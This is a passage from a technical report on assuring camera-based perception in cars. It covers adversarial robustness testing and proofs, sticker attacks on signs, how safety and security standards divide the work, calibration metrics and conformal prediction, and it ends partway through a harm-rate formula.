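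share proved robust ≤ *A*(*ε*) ≤ share that survived the attacks

Most attacks use the model's own gradients. The tester calculates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If the model's answer becomes wrong, the model is not robust at that image. If the attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed.

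*RobustBench*, a benchmark for adversarial robustness by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration with 50 images, of which the model classifies 46 correctly. After a simple attack, it still classifies 29 correctly. A more accurate attack reduces this to 27, and adding another reduces it to 26. The same model's measured robust accuracy therefore falls from 58% to 52% when stronger attacks are used.

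Weak attacks have misled researchers much more seriously than that. An old copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, has entries up to late 2020. Four of the published defences it lists classify at least 89% of unchanged images correctly, but less than 2% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. A model with no defence scores 94.78% on unchanged images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A supplier that quotes a robust accuracy therefore also has to say which attacks it used.

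A proof covers every change in the set at once. The program replaces each pixel value with a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and calculates the range of possible results at every layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change in the set can alter the answer.

These ranges tend to become too wide. If a network subtracts a value from itself, the result is always zero, but a program that tracks only the range of each copy, 0.4 to 0.6, computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the result. The leading programs also track how values depend on each other and split hard problems into cases, which takes time. If time runs out, the image counts as unproved even if the model is robust there.

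One of the competition's benchmarks is detailed enough to calculate both bounds. Its designer trained two networks on CIFAR-10 for an L∞ radius of 2/255 and gave the winning program, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones.

| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
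|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The wide network has the lower proved figure but may be the more robust of the two. If a safety standard required proof for 65% of images, the standard network would pass and the wide one would fail, possibly only because its proofs take longer. A carmaker might accept that, since it would rather reject a good model than trust an unproved one. It would still have to specify the verification program and the time limit along with the threshold.

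### How robust current models are

The model with the highest robust accuracy on Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 leaderboard dates from 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, counts 98 models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024, so the record was probably about two years old by then. The table compares this model with models from the verification competition. All radii use the L∞ norm.

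| Images | Radius | Correct on unchanged images | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Attacks, so at most this |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Proof, so at least this |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Proof, so at least this |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Proof, so at least this |

The best accuracy under attack in late 2020 was 65.87%, so it rose by about eight percentage points in nearly four years. Input changes that a person would hardly see still turn about 20 in every 100 of the best model's answers from right to wrong.

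The two results at 8/255 come from different networks, so they are not bounds on the same robust accuracy. Developers train some networks to make proofs easier, but at this radius that training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. A sign detector that got 43% of normal pictures wrong would be useless even without an attack. For now, a carmaker that wants a usable detector would probably have to rely on attacks for most of its evidence at this radius.

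CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, but the competition also includes a benchmark with German traffic signs. The benchmark's designers trained three classifiers that store most of their parameters as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The best one classifies 96.45% of the German test images correctly. They chose three images for each classifier and set five L∞ radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255), which made 45 cases.

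No program proved any of the 45 cases robust. α,β-CROWN found a harmful change in 36 of them, the runner-up Vibecheck in 22, and PyRAT, which came third overall, in only one. A company that used only PyRAT might have thought its sign classifier was quite hard to fool. These classifiers contain steps that turn any number into +1 or −1, which give a gradient-based attack almost no indication of how to change the input. That may be why the programs' results differ so much. RobustBench doesn't accept models without useful gradients, because they often resist standard attacks without being much more robust.

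The 45 cases don't give a robust accuracy for traffic signs either. They involve at most nine different images, and the results for each image are closely related because a harmful change within radius 3 is also within radius 5, 10 and 15. A carmaker would need hundreds of independent images, as it would for unfamiliar signs.

Proofs also depend on the program that produces them. In the competition's main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, which still came fourth, and one for the winner. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool. A safety assessor would have to decide how far to trust a verifier with that history. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check, which would make the program's history less important.

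A verifier's clean record can mean little if the benchmark cannot expose a false proof. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in a benchmark of vision transformers, compared with 123 for the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find an attack, and they warn that it may therefore miss errors in the verifiers. ACT may be right about all 200 cases, but no counterexamples turned up against which its proofs could be checked.

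Rounding causes a smaller problem. Many programs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas a real chip rounds every result. The competition's organisers check counterexamples with fixed software and say that borderline cases could turn out differently elsewhere. A carmaker that ran its proofs on a workstation would need to know that any difference in rounding on the car's chip doesn't invalidate them.

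### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the classifier instead of analysing it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) do this by adding random noise to each of many copies of an image, classifying each copy, and returning the most common answer. They draw the noise for each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.

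This makes the answer stable because a small change to the image barely alters the collection of noisy copies. Suppose the original classifier gives the most common answer with probability *p*. If an attacker adds a change *δ* before the noise, the probability of that answer is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖₂ / *σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The answer remains the most common one as long as this value is above one half, which holds for every change with an L2 norm below

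*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With noise of *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16.

Because testers have to estimate *p* from samples, the guarantee is statistical. For 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99, they need 688 noisy copies that all receive the same answer, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001. The guarantee also applies only to the classifier with added noise, so the car would have to classify several noisy copies of every frame. RobustBench normally excludes models with random steps, but Croce and colleagues mention this method among the exceptions that offer real guarantees.

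A radius of 1.16 is much smaller than it looks. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image can alter each of the 150,528 values by

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

which is about three-quarters of one level out of 255. On a 32 by 32 image, the same radius allows about five levels per value. On a camera frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, it allows about an eighth of a level. An L2 radius without an image size therefore says little about what an attacker could do.

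Stickers are far outside the guarantee. If an attacker changes a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by half the available range, the norm is

√(20 × 20 × 3 × 0.5²) ≈ 17.3

although the patch covers less than 1% of the image. Within a radius of 1.16, the attacker could change only five values by that amount, which is less than two whole pixels. To cover the patch with *p* = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 7.4, more than seven times the difference between black and white. No sign would be recognisable in such a picture. A useful guarantee against stickers would have to limit the area an attacker can change and allow any colours inside it.

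### Stickers on real signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a different sign. The attack succeeded in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. It therefore worked despite changes in distance and angle that a calculation on a single image would ignore.

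But these are success rates against one classifier, which is only a small part of a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues took attacks from earlier research and tested them on the sign recognition systems in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they didn't carry over well to other systems, and overall success was much lower than the earlier research would suggest.

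Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they have recognised it, even if later frames don't show it. To hide a stop sign, the attacker therefore has to prevent recognition almost continuously. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 85% of frames and the car has 60 frames in which to see it. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all of them would be 0.85⁶⁰, or about 1 in 17,000. Real frames resemble each other, so the attacker's chances would be better, but a success rate of 85% per frame doesn't mean that 85% of cars miss the sign.

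The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a system stores a false speed limit after a few frames, the attacker needs to fool it only briefly. Carmakers therefore can't assume that laboratory tests always exaggerate the danger. They have to test the detector and the memory together, with separate tests for hidden and invented signs, and decide how many frames an attack must fool to count as successful.

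Like any attack-based test, these physical tests can miss attacks that would work. A patch may fail because it was badly designed for that car, and someone who knows more about the car's software might make a better one. The results can also become outdated when a software update changes which patches work. A low success rate against a commercial car is therefore only limited evidence that it would resist other attacks.

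### The case for leaving attacks to security

One view is that safety engineers should leave adversarial examples to cybersecurity engineers, because attacks don't occur at a stable rate. Drivers meet heavy rain about as often from one year to the next. But if someone publishes an adversarial patch that makes a popular car model brake, the number of such patches on the road could go from zero to hundreds within a week.

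A single patch could also cause 2,000 cases of unwanted braking a day if 2,000 cars of one model pass it daily. A test drive of 300,000 km without unwanted braking, as in the earlier example, would give no information about this risk, because nobody had put up the patch yet.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, by contrast, analysts carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), rating each threat by the impact of a successful attack and by how feasible the attack is. They don't have to estimate how many people will attempt it. That seems a sensible way to treat deliberate acts. A security team can also plan responses that have no place in a normal hazard analysis, such as an urgent update after someone publishes an attack.

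ISO 21448 supports this division by excluding cybersecurity threats from its scope. But the overview table in its introduction is less clear about a patch on a sign. The table assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434 and the impact of a vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure, to ISO 21448. A road sign is passive infrastructure, but a detector's weakness to stickers could also be a vehicle security vulnerability, depending on how broadly one reads that term.

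### The case for keeping them in the safety analysis

The opposing view is that SOTIF covers a detector's sensitivity to small marks on signs, even when attackers can exploit it. Signs fade, lose paint, and collect dirt and ordinary stickers. If a small mark can make the detector miss a stop sign, the car is in danger whether or not anyone meant the mark to cause that. A safety team that ignored this sensitivity because attackers can exploit it would also overlook its accidental triggers.

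A carmaker could measure how often accidental marks appear on signs by inspecting a sample of roads. If one sign in 500 has a sticker on it, and the detector misreads 2% of those signs, stickers cause it to misread about one sign in 25,000. The 2% must be measured on signs with ordinary stickers. The success rate of patches designed to fool the detector would be far too high, because hardly any ordinary sticker has the worst possible pattern in the worst possible place.

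There is also evidence that robustness to attacks differs from robustness to ordinary conditions. Croce and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog and tested an ordinary model and three models trained to resist attacks. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, and the other three got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. A carmaker that replaced its detector with a more attack-resistant one could therefore make its cars worse in fog, so it would still need something like the haze test on the stop-sign detector.

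Fog seems to be an unfavourable case. According to Croce and colleagues, training against attacks helps on average across all the types of image damage in the same collection. The claim that one weakness causes both problems is therefore partly right. A model that tolerates attacks may also tolerate noise, but the carmaker has to measure each condition that matters on the road.

Safety engineers can take responsibility for marks that occur without malicious intent, sampling them according to how often they occur. Security engineers can take responsibility for the worst marks that an attacker with given skills and access could make. If the work is split this way, each team may assume the other has tested the detector, particularly as neither standard specifies which changes to try or what attack success rate is too high.

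Other standards come closer to setting a robustness requirement. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare several standards and report that ISO/PAS 8800 directly addresses a lack of robustness and recommends testing for it. They also report that UL 4600 explicitly names vulnerability to adversarial attacks and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. This is stronger evidence than the headings of ISO/PAS 8800 alone, but a recommendation to test robustness doesn't set a perturbation radius or a pass mark.

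### A joint analysis and its ratings

Pavlitska and colleagues propose that the safety and security teams work together. They argue that weaknesses in neural networks lead to failures that neither team's analysis fully covers. On robustness, they say that the same sensitivity to small changes both causes dangerous failures and lets attackers manipulate the system.

Their workflow combines TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) from ISO 26262. Both analyses use the same description of the system, here the camera-based perception of a car at SAE level 3 or above. Safety analysts then look for ways a weakness could cause a hazard, while security analysts identify what needs protection and how someone might attack it. Each group rates its risks by its own method. The company can then compare the resulting safety goals with the security analysts' decisions on how to treat each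 threat.

Taking the safety half of the analysis from a standard about faults is slightly odd, since a detector misled by a sticker may be working exactly as its developers built it. Pavlitska and colleagues chose HARA and TARA because the main automotive standards require them and set out their steps. A version based on the SOTIF process would fit the problem better and could keep the same shared description of the system.

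They apply the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, high demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. The table shows the three threats they analyse for robustness.

| Threat | Feasibility, with reason | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker places a specially made object in the scene | Medium: needs physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
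| An attacker adds manipulated images to the training data | High: easy to inject | High | Monitoring the integrity of the data |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs to be physically close | High | Physical robustness, training against attacks |

Two of these threats involve adversarial examples. Manipulated training images change what the model learns, so they need different tests. Their feasibility rating is also questionable, at least for a carmaker that collects its own pictures. Getting images into a private training set sounds harder than putting a sticker on a parked car, but it is rated more feasible.

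Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on incident data or the views of several experts. The ratings are reasonable for their intended purpose, a qualitative analysis to find the weaknesses that most need attention. A more basic problem with using them to accept or reject a detector is that none of the reasons in the table refers to how robust the model is.

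Suppose a carmaker tests two detectors with the same set of stickers. One misses the vehicle ahead in 85% of approaches and the other in 5%. Both attacks require getting close to the vehicle and could cause a crash if they succeed, so by the reasoning given, both threats have medium feasibility and high risk. If the company then follows the advice to train its detector against attacks, it can't tell from the rating whether the training has worked.

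In the workflow, analysts could base the feasibility rating on how often an attack succeeds against the whole recognition system, for a stated sticker size, level of attacker knowledge and number of attempts. A success rate of 5% would then count in the detector's favour, but if someone found a more effective sticker, the security team would have to repeat the test and revise the rating. The safety team could test the same system on naturally dirty and damaged signs, but would need a separate limit for those.

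## Stated confidence against actual accuracy: calibration and guaranteed coverage

Calibration is easier to test than resistance to attacks, because a carmaker needs only labelled images and the model's confidence score for each answer. Choosing the images is harder, and deciding what a good result means for safety is harder still.

### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. According to Henne and colleagues, *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, such as motion blur or sensor error, and more data will not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is doubt about which model is correct, and it would disappear if developers had the full data distribution.

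Suppose a blurred speed limit sign could be a 30 or an 80. If 60% of the training signs with this kind of blur were 30s, a well-trained classifier gives "30" a softmax score of about 0.6, and training on more pictures of the same quality won't reduce that uncertainty. The score reflects noise in the data but not lack of knowledge, because it comes only from the one trained model in the car. Other models that would have fitted the training data equally well might disagree completely about an unfamiliar sign.

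One remedy is a deep ensemble, in which developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their outputs. Suppose five networks each give the blurred sign a score of 0.6 for "30". On an unfamiliar sign, three of them give "30" a score of 0.99 and two give it 0.01. The average is about 0.6 for both signs, but the networks disagree only on the unfamiliar one. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, and runs the same image through it several times with different parts switched off at random. Both methods need more computing for every frame, and networks trained on the same pictures can still all make the same mistake.

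### Expected calibration error and scoring rules

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major measures of calibration. The best known is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort *N* predictions into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence *c̄_b* in each bin with the share of correct answers *ȳ_b*:

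ECE = Σ_b (*n_b* / *N*) × |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b*. Suppose 800 predictions average 95% confidence and 90% are right, and another 200 average 65% confidence and 55% are right. The ECE is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

Two of the seven disadvantages that Lane lists for the ECE matter a good deal for a pass mark. The ECE of the same model tends to fall as the test set grows, so a carmaker can't fairly compare two suppliers that used different numbers of images. Errors in small probabilities also barely change the ECE. If a model predicts a 0.1% chance of a pedestrian in scenes where the true rate is 1%, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.9 percentage points.

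Scoring rules avoid bins by giving each prediction its own penalty. Let *cᵢ* be the stated confidence in answer *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two main rules are

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

log loss = −(1/*N*) Σ [*yᵢ* ln *cᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *cᵢ*)]

Lower scores are better for both, and both are *strictly proper*, which means that a model gets its best average score only by stating the true probability. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer scores 0.92 at 60% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%, so a single mislabelled test image can ruin the result. Neither rule measures calibration alone, since a model can also lower its score by being right more often.

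### The same 93% in clear weather and in fog

Suppose a detector gives every answer with 93% confidence. It is right 97% of the time in clear weather, which accounts for 90% of frames, and 57% of the time in fog, which accounts for the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 57% = 93%

and its ECE is exactly zero. In fog, however, its confidence is 36 points too high. Software that relies on the score would expect 7 wrong answers in 100 and get 43.

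Lane thinks the maximum calibration error, which takes the worst bin instead of the average, may be the most suitable measure for safety-critical uses. It doesn't help here, because all the predictions fall into one bin and the error in that bin is zero. Testers have to separate the frames by weather first. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 4 points for the clear frames and 36 for the foggy ones. A sample of 100 independent foggy frames is enough to show this gap, because the margin of error on the 57% accuracy is about 10 points either way.

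Testers can only do this for conditions they have thought of. Lane describes a *grouping diagram*, which splits the predictions in each bin into two groups by their input features, choosing the split that maximizes the difference in accuracy. It could reveal the fog problem even if nobody had labelled the weather, but it requires access to the features, which a supplier may not provide.

The scoring rules do distinguish this detector from one that makes the same mistakes but states 97% confidence in clear weather and 57% in fog. Both have an ECE of zero, but the detector with constant confidence has a Brier score of 0.065 and a log loss of 0.254, while the one that adjusts to the weather has 0.051 and 0.190. Without the second detector for comparison, though, a carmaker couldn't tell from a Brier score of 0.065 that anything was wrong.

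*Recalibration*, the usual repair, doesn't work here either. Developers fit a function to a finished model's outputs to bring its stated confidence closer to its observed accuracy. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number before the softmax, while isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. Both methods use only the model's scores. If those scores are the same in clear weather and in fog, no function of them can distinguish the two conditions.

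### Objects that never receive a score

A classifier gives an answer for every image, but an object detector can miss a pedestrian entirely, leaving no confidence score to compare with the truth. The standard measure for detectors, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), covers only the boxes that the detector reports. It uses the ECE formula but replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct.

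Suppose a detector finds eight pedestrians with 90% confidence, reports one false pedestrian with 60% confidence, and misses two. The D-ECE is

(8/9) × 0.1 + (1/9) × 0.6 ≈ 0.16

If it misses 20 pedestrians instead of two, the D-ECE is still 0.16.

Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, varied the confidence a box needed in order to count and recorded which cut-off gave the best score on each measure. D-ECE was best near 1.0, where the detector discards almost everything and is graded on a few easy objects. Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, was best near 0, where the detector keeps hundreds of boxes per image. A company that reported the best value of each could badly mislead an engineer, because the two values come from different cut-offs.

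Park and colleagues propose an object-level calibration error (OCE), which averages over the real objects in the test images instead of over the reported boxes:

OCE = (1/*M*) Σⱼ Σ_c (*y*ⱼ(*c*) − *p̄*ⱼ(*c*))²

*M* is the number of objects, *y*ⱼ(*c*) is 1 for the correct class of object *j* and 0 for the others, and *p̄*ⱼ(*c*) is the average score for class *c* among the boxes that overlap the object enough. A missed object gets a penalty of 1. This measure gave the best result at a cut-off of about 0.3, a common choice in practice, for one of their detectors and at about 0.5 for another.

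But the formula leaves out boxes that overlap no object, so a detector could report any number of vehicles on an empty road without affecting its OCE. OCE therefore measures missed stop signs reasonably well but is a poor measure of unwanted braking. Lane describes a *quadratic global calibration* score that counts both missed objects and false boxes. It is the average of one term per real object, (*c* − 1)², with *c* = 0 if the detector missed it, and one term per false box, *c*². The score is 0.22 for the detector that missed two pedestrians and 0.70 for the one that missed 20.

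Engineers must also decide what counts as "correct". Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, argue that confidence should also reflect how well a box fits the object, and propose a measure that compares confidence with average overlap. For very small objects, even overlap may be the wrong measure, because an error of a few pixels can eliminate most of it. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared drone images, replaces overlap with another measure of how closely two boxes match. This change raised the confidence target for 83.8% of the matched boxes with an overlap below 0.5. The same detector could therefore count as overconfident under one definition and underconfident under another.

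Driving also requires knowing whether the road ahead is empty, but a detector gives no probability for that. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive one from the scores of two common detectors. For test regions of one fixed size, the calibration error was 0.99, close to the worst possible value. Platt scaling, a recalibration method, reduced it to 0.002. But when the test regions differed in size from those used to fit the recalibration, the error returned to roughly its original level.

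Averages also hide differences within the image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) compared a recalibration that treated the whole image alike, which had an ECE of 1.1%, with one that accounted for each box's position, which had an ECE of 2.2%. Maps of the error across the image showed that the second method was clearly better calibrated from place to place, so a company choosing by ECE would have picked the wrong method.

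### What a change of conditions does to calibration

Recalibration fits a model to a particular dataset, and the fit may not hold on other data. Ovadia and colleagues documented this problem for image classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). As they distorted test images more heavily, calibration got worse with every method they tried, though least with ensembles. Good calibration on ordinary images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones.

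Kuzucu and colleagues measured a similar effect in object detection. They took a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and recalibrated it with isotonic regression, once on COCO pictures and once on pictures from another collection, Objects365. They then tested both versions on new COCO pictures. Cal-DETR, in the table, is a related detector whose developers built calibration into its training.

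| Detector | Data used to recalibrate it | D-ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 12.8 |
| Cal-DETR | None | 8.7 |
| Original with isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 |
| Original with isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 |

A correction applied after training, which takes little computation, worked far better than special training when the data matched. It was worse than no correction when the data came from a different collection, even though both collections consist of ordinary photographs. A carmaker that recalibrates its detector on German roads therefore can't assume that the calibration will hold in Britain.

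A mismatch doesn't always do this much damage. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites another result by the same team, in artificial fog. Isotonic regression fitted on images without added fog still reduced the calibration error, measured with box position taken into account, from 18.5 to 10.0 points. The detector placed its boxes less accurately in fog, however, and correcting the scores could not change that.

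Taylor and colleagues also cite a detector trained on one set of driving images and tested on another. At its chosen cut-off, only 13.2% of the boxes it reported were wrong, but it missed 58.1% of the objects. When conditions change, a detector may mostly fail by missing objects, which D-ECE does not count.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether newer models are better calibrated. Henne and colleagues blame growing model size, among other things, for overconfidence. Lane cites later work in which a model's structure mattered more than its size, and recent models, especially those that don't use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. A carmaker can't infer calibration from a model's age or size, so it has to test the model it intends to use.

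### Split conformal prediction with 1,000 examples

Conformal prediction builds a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It uses the model's scores even if they are inaccurate, and doesn't try to correct them. Suppose a carmaker wants a sign classifier's sets to leave out the right answer at most 5% of the time. In the *split* version of the method, the carmaker keeps the model unchanged and sets aside 1,000 labelled images that weren't used in training.

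1. For each of the 1,000 images, the engineers calculate how badly the model did on the true label, for example *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the softmax score of the true label.
2. They sort the 1,000 values of *s* from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate the rank (1,000 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.95 and round it up to 951. The 951st smallest value becomes the threshold *q*.
4. For a new image, the system returns every label with 1 − *p* ≤ *q*.

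If *q* is 0.8, the set contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.2. A picture with scores of 0.70 for "stop", 0.25 for "give way" and 0.05 for "no entry" gets the set {stop, give way}. The car could then prepare to stop without deciding which sign it is.

The guarantee assumes that the new image and the 1,000 calibration images are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If no two values of *s* are equal, the new image's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, so its chance of being among the 951 smallest is 951/1,001, or just over 95%. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model produces larger sets, and a very poor one can reach 95% by returning nearly every label each time, so a coverage figure means little without the average size of the sets.

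The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 1,000 images, the true coverage will usually lie within about 1.4 points of 95%. A more serious limitation is that it is an average over conditions. Coverage of 98% in clear weather and 68% in fog gives

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

so the fog problem can come straight back. And once the car has driven into a fog bank, its next thousand frames are all foggy. They no longer resemble a random draw from the calibration images, and the guarantee lapses just when the car needs it. A new class of sign is worse still, because the right answer isn't on the model's list and no set can contain it.

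### Weights and groups

Weighted variants try to deal with a shift by giving some calibration examples more influence on the threshold. In fog, foggy examples would count for more. If engineers knew exactly how much more or less common each kind of image had become, they could restore the guarantee, but they rarely do. Taylor and colleagues point out that the bound for a general weighted method includes a penalty for the remaining difference between calibration and test data, and nobody can measure that penalty in practice. The weights are therefore educated guesses, but they can still help. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data that changed abruptly, in which weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, with a target of 20%.

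Group-wise variants calculate a separate threshold for each condition. The guarantee then applies within each group, provided that new images in the group resemble its calibration images. This solves the fog problem if the car can detect fog, but each group needs enough calibration images. With 100 foggy images, the threshold is the 96th smallest value, and the true coverage could easily be four percentage points off. With fewer than 19 images, no finite threshold can guarantee 95% coverage. Hawkins's stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage, so the minimum would be 19 × 1,728 = 32,832 images.

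### A 20% miss budget in fog and at night

For an object detector, the obvious thing to guarantee is a limit on missed objects. Taylor and colleagues did this with *conformal risk control*, an extension of the same idea, and a YOLOv8 detector that they left unchanged. They allowed it to miss an average of 20% of the objects in an image. For each kind of weather, they looked for the highest confidence cut-off *τ* that satisfies

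(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R*(*τ*) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.20

where *n* is the number of calibration images and *R*(*τ*) is the average share of objects missed at that cut-off. With 100 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects in the calibration images. The missing 0.8 points are the price of working with a small sample.

The test used DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single cut-off for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the allowed miss rate for fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate cut-off for each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in every condition, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

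Detection was much worse at night on another set of driving images, where a cut-off chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects. Separate cut-offs for night brought the misses back within the allowed limit, but the detector then reported 43 to 117 false boxes per image. Conformal risk control met its guarantee, but the result would be useless for driving. The carmaker can still learn from it that no cut-off makes this detector acceptable at night, which an average calibration error would not show.

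The car also has to know the weather to choose a cut-off, and the team could not isolate fog when it tried to recognise the weather from the camera alone. All missed objects count equally, whether they are parked vans or children. The 20% limit on missed objects is very generous. By the formula, a limit of one object in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 calibration images per condition, with no missed objects in any of them.

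Engineers have tried the same approach on railway signals, using 3,414 pictures taken from the driver's cab. According to Taylor and colleagues, the method kept the cut-off fixed and enlarged the boxes until they covered enough of the signals. Two of the three detectors could not reach the required coverage this way, because some images had no box to enlarge.

### Why a calibrated model can be useless

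Lane points out that if 60% of the examples in a test belong to one class, a program that ignores the picture and always gives that class with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its output adds no information beyond the test statistics. Calibration therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

*Selective prediction* provides one. The system rejects answers with a confidence below some value *t*, and testers report two numbers:

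rejection rate = (answers with *cᵢ* < *t*) / (all answers)

accepted error rate = (wrong answers with *cᵢ* ≥ *t*) / (answers with *cᵢ* ≥ *t*)

The table applies this to three hypothetical detectors. They make the same mistakes, 3% of the time in clear weather and 43% in fog, but assign different confidence scores to their answers. Each detector rejects the 10% of its answers with the lowest confidence, breaking ties at random.

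| Stated confidence in clear weather and in fog | ECE | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 93% and 93% | 0 points | 7% |
| 97% and 57% | 0 points | 3% |
| 80% and 30% | 18 points | 3% |

The constant detector passes any test of overall calibration, but rejecting its low-confidence answers doesn't lower its error rate. The underconfident detector fails the calibration test badly, but its scores are in the right order, so it rejects exactly the foggy answers. If a car uses confidence only to decide when to hand over to a fallback, the right order is enough. The requirement has to include the rejection rate, because almost any detector can achieve a low error rate by rejecting most of its answers, and a car that slows down for half its frames isn't very useful.

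A missed object has no box to reject, so the system would have to reject the whole frame. Park and colleagues tested how well the average confidence of a detector's boxes tracks its accuracy on the same image. Across four detectors, the correlation was 0.46 to 0.54 on ordinary photographs, 0.23 to 0.40 on street scenes, and 0.20 to 0.26 on street scenes with artificial fog. They got higher correlations by subtracting a multiple of the average confidence of the boxes the detector had discarded, which tends to rise when the detector is uncertain. The correlation was then 0.59 to 0.66 on the photographs but only 0.28 to 0.35 in fog. The improved scores are therefore still a weak guide to which frames to reject in fog, where a car would most want to reject them.

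Some decisions do need the actual number. Taylor and colleagues propose a rule for a user who would accept *λ* false alarms to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability *p* of being real, keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and dropping it a cost of *λp*, so the system should keep the box whenever

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*)

With *λ* = 9, the system keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. Suppose a faint shape in fog gets a stated probability of 5%, but shapes like it are pedestrians 15% of the time. Because the stated probability is too low, the system drops a box it should have kept.

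Calibration therefore affects safety only through what the car does with the scores. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) lists a calibrated error rate alongside precision, recall and robustness as measurable properties, and asks which combination best represents the safety guarantee. With calibrated scores, engineers could judge how lenient the alert threshold of 0.80 is in the hands-off motorway system that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, because a score of 0.80 would mean a one-in-five chance that the car is somewhere the system was not meant to operate.

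## From model scores to the rate of harm

A detector's errors matter for safety only if they can lead to an injury, so a carmaker that wants to limit them has to estimate how often they do. For a single condition, such as passing a large overhead sign, the expected number of injuries per kilometre is a product of four factors:

*R* = *f* × *e* × *b* × *h*

- *f* is how often per kilometre the car meets the condition.
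- *e* is the probability that the model makes an error in it.
- *b* is the probability that the error makes the car behave dangerously.
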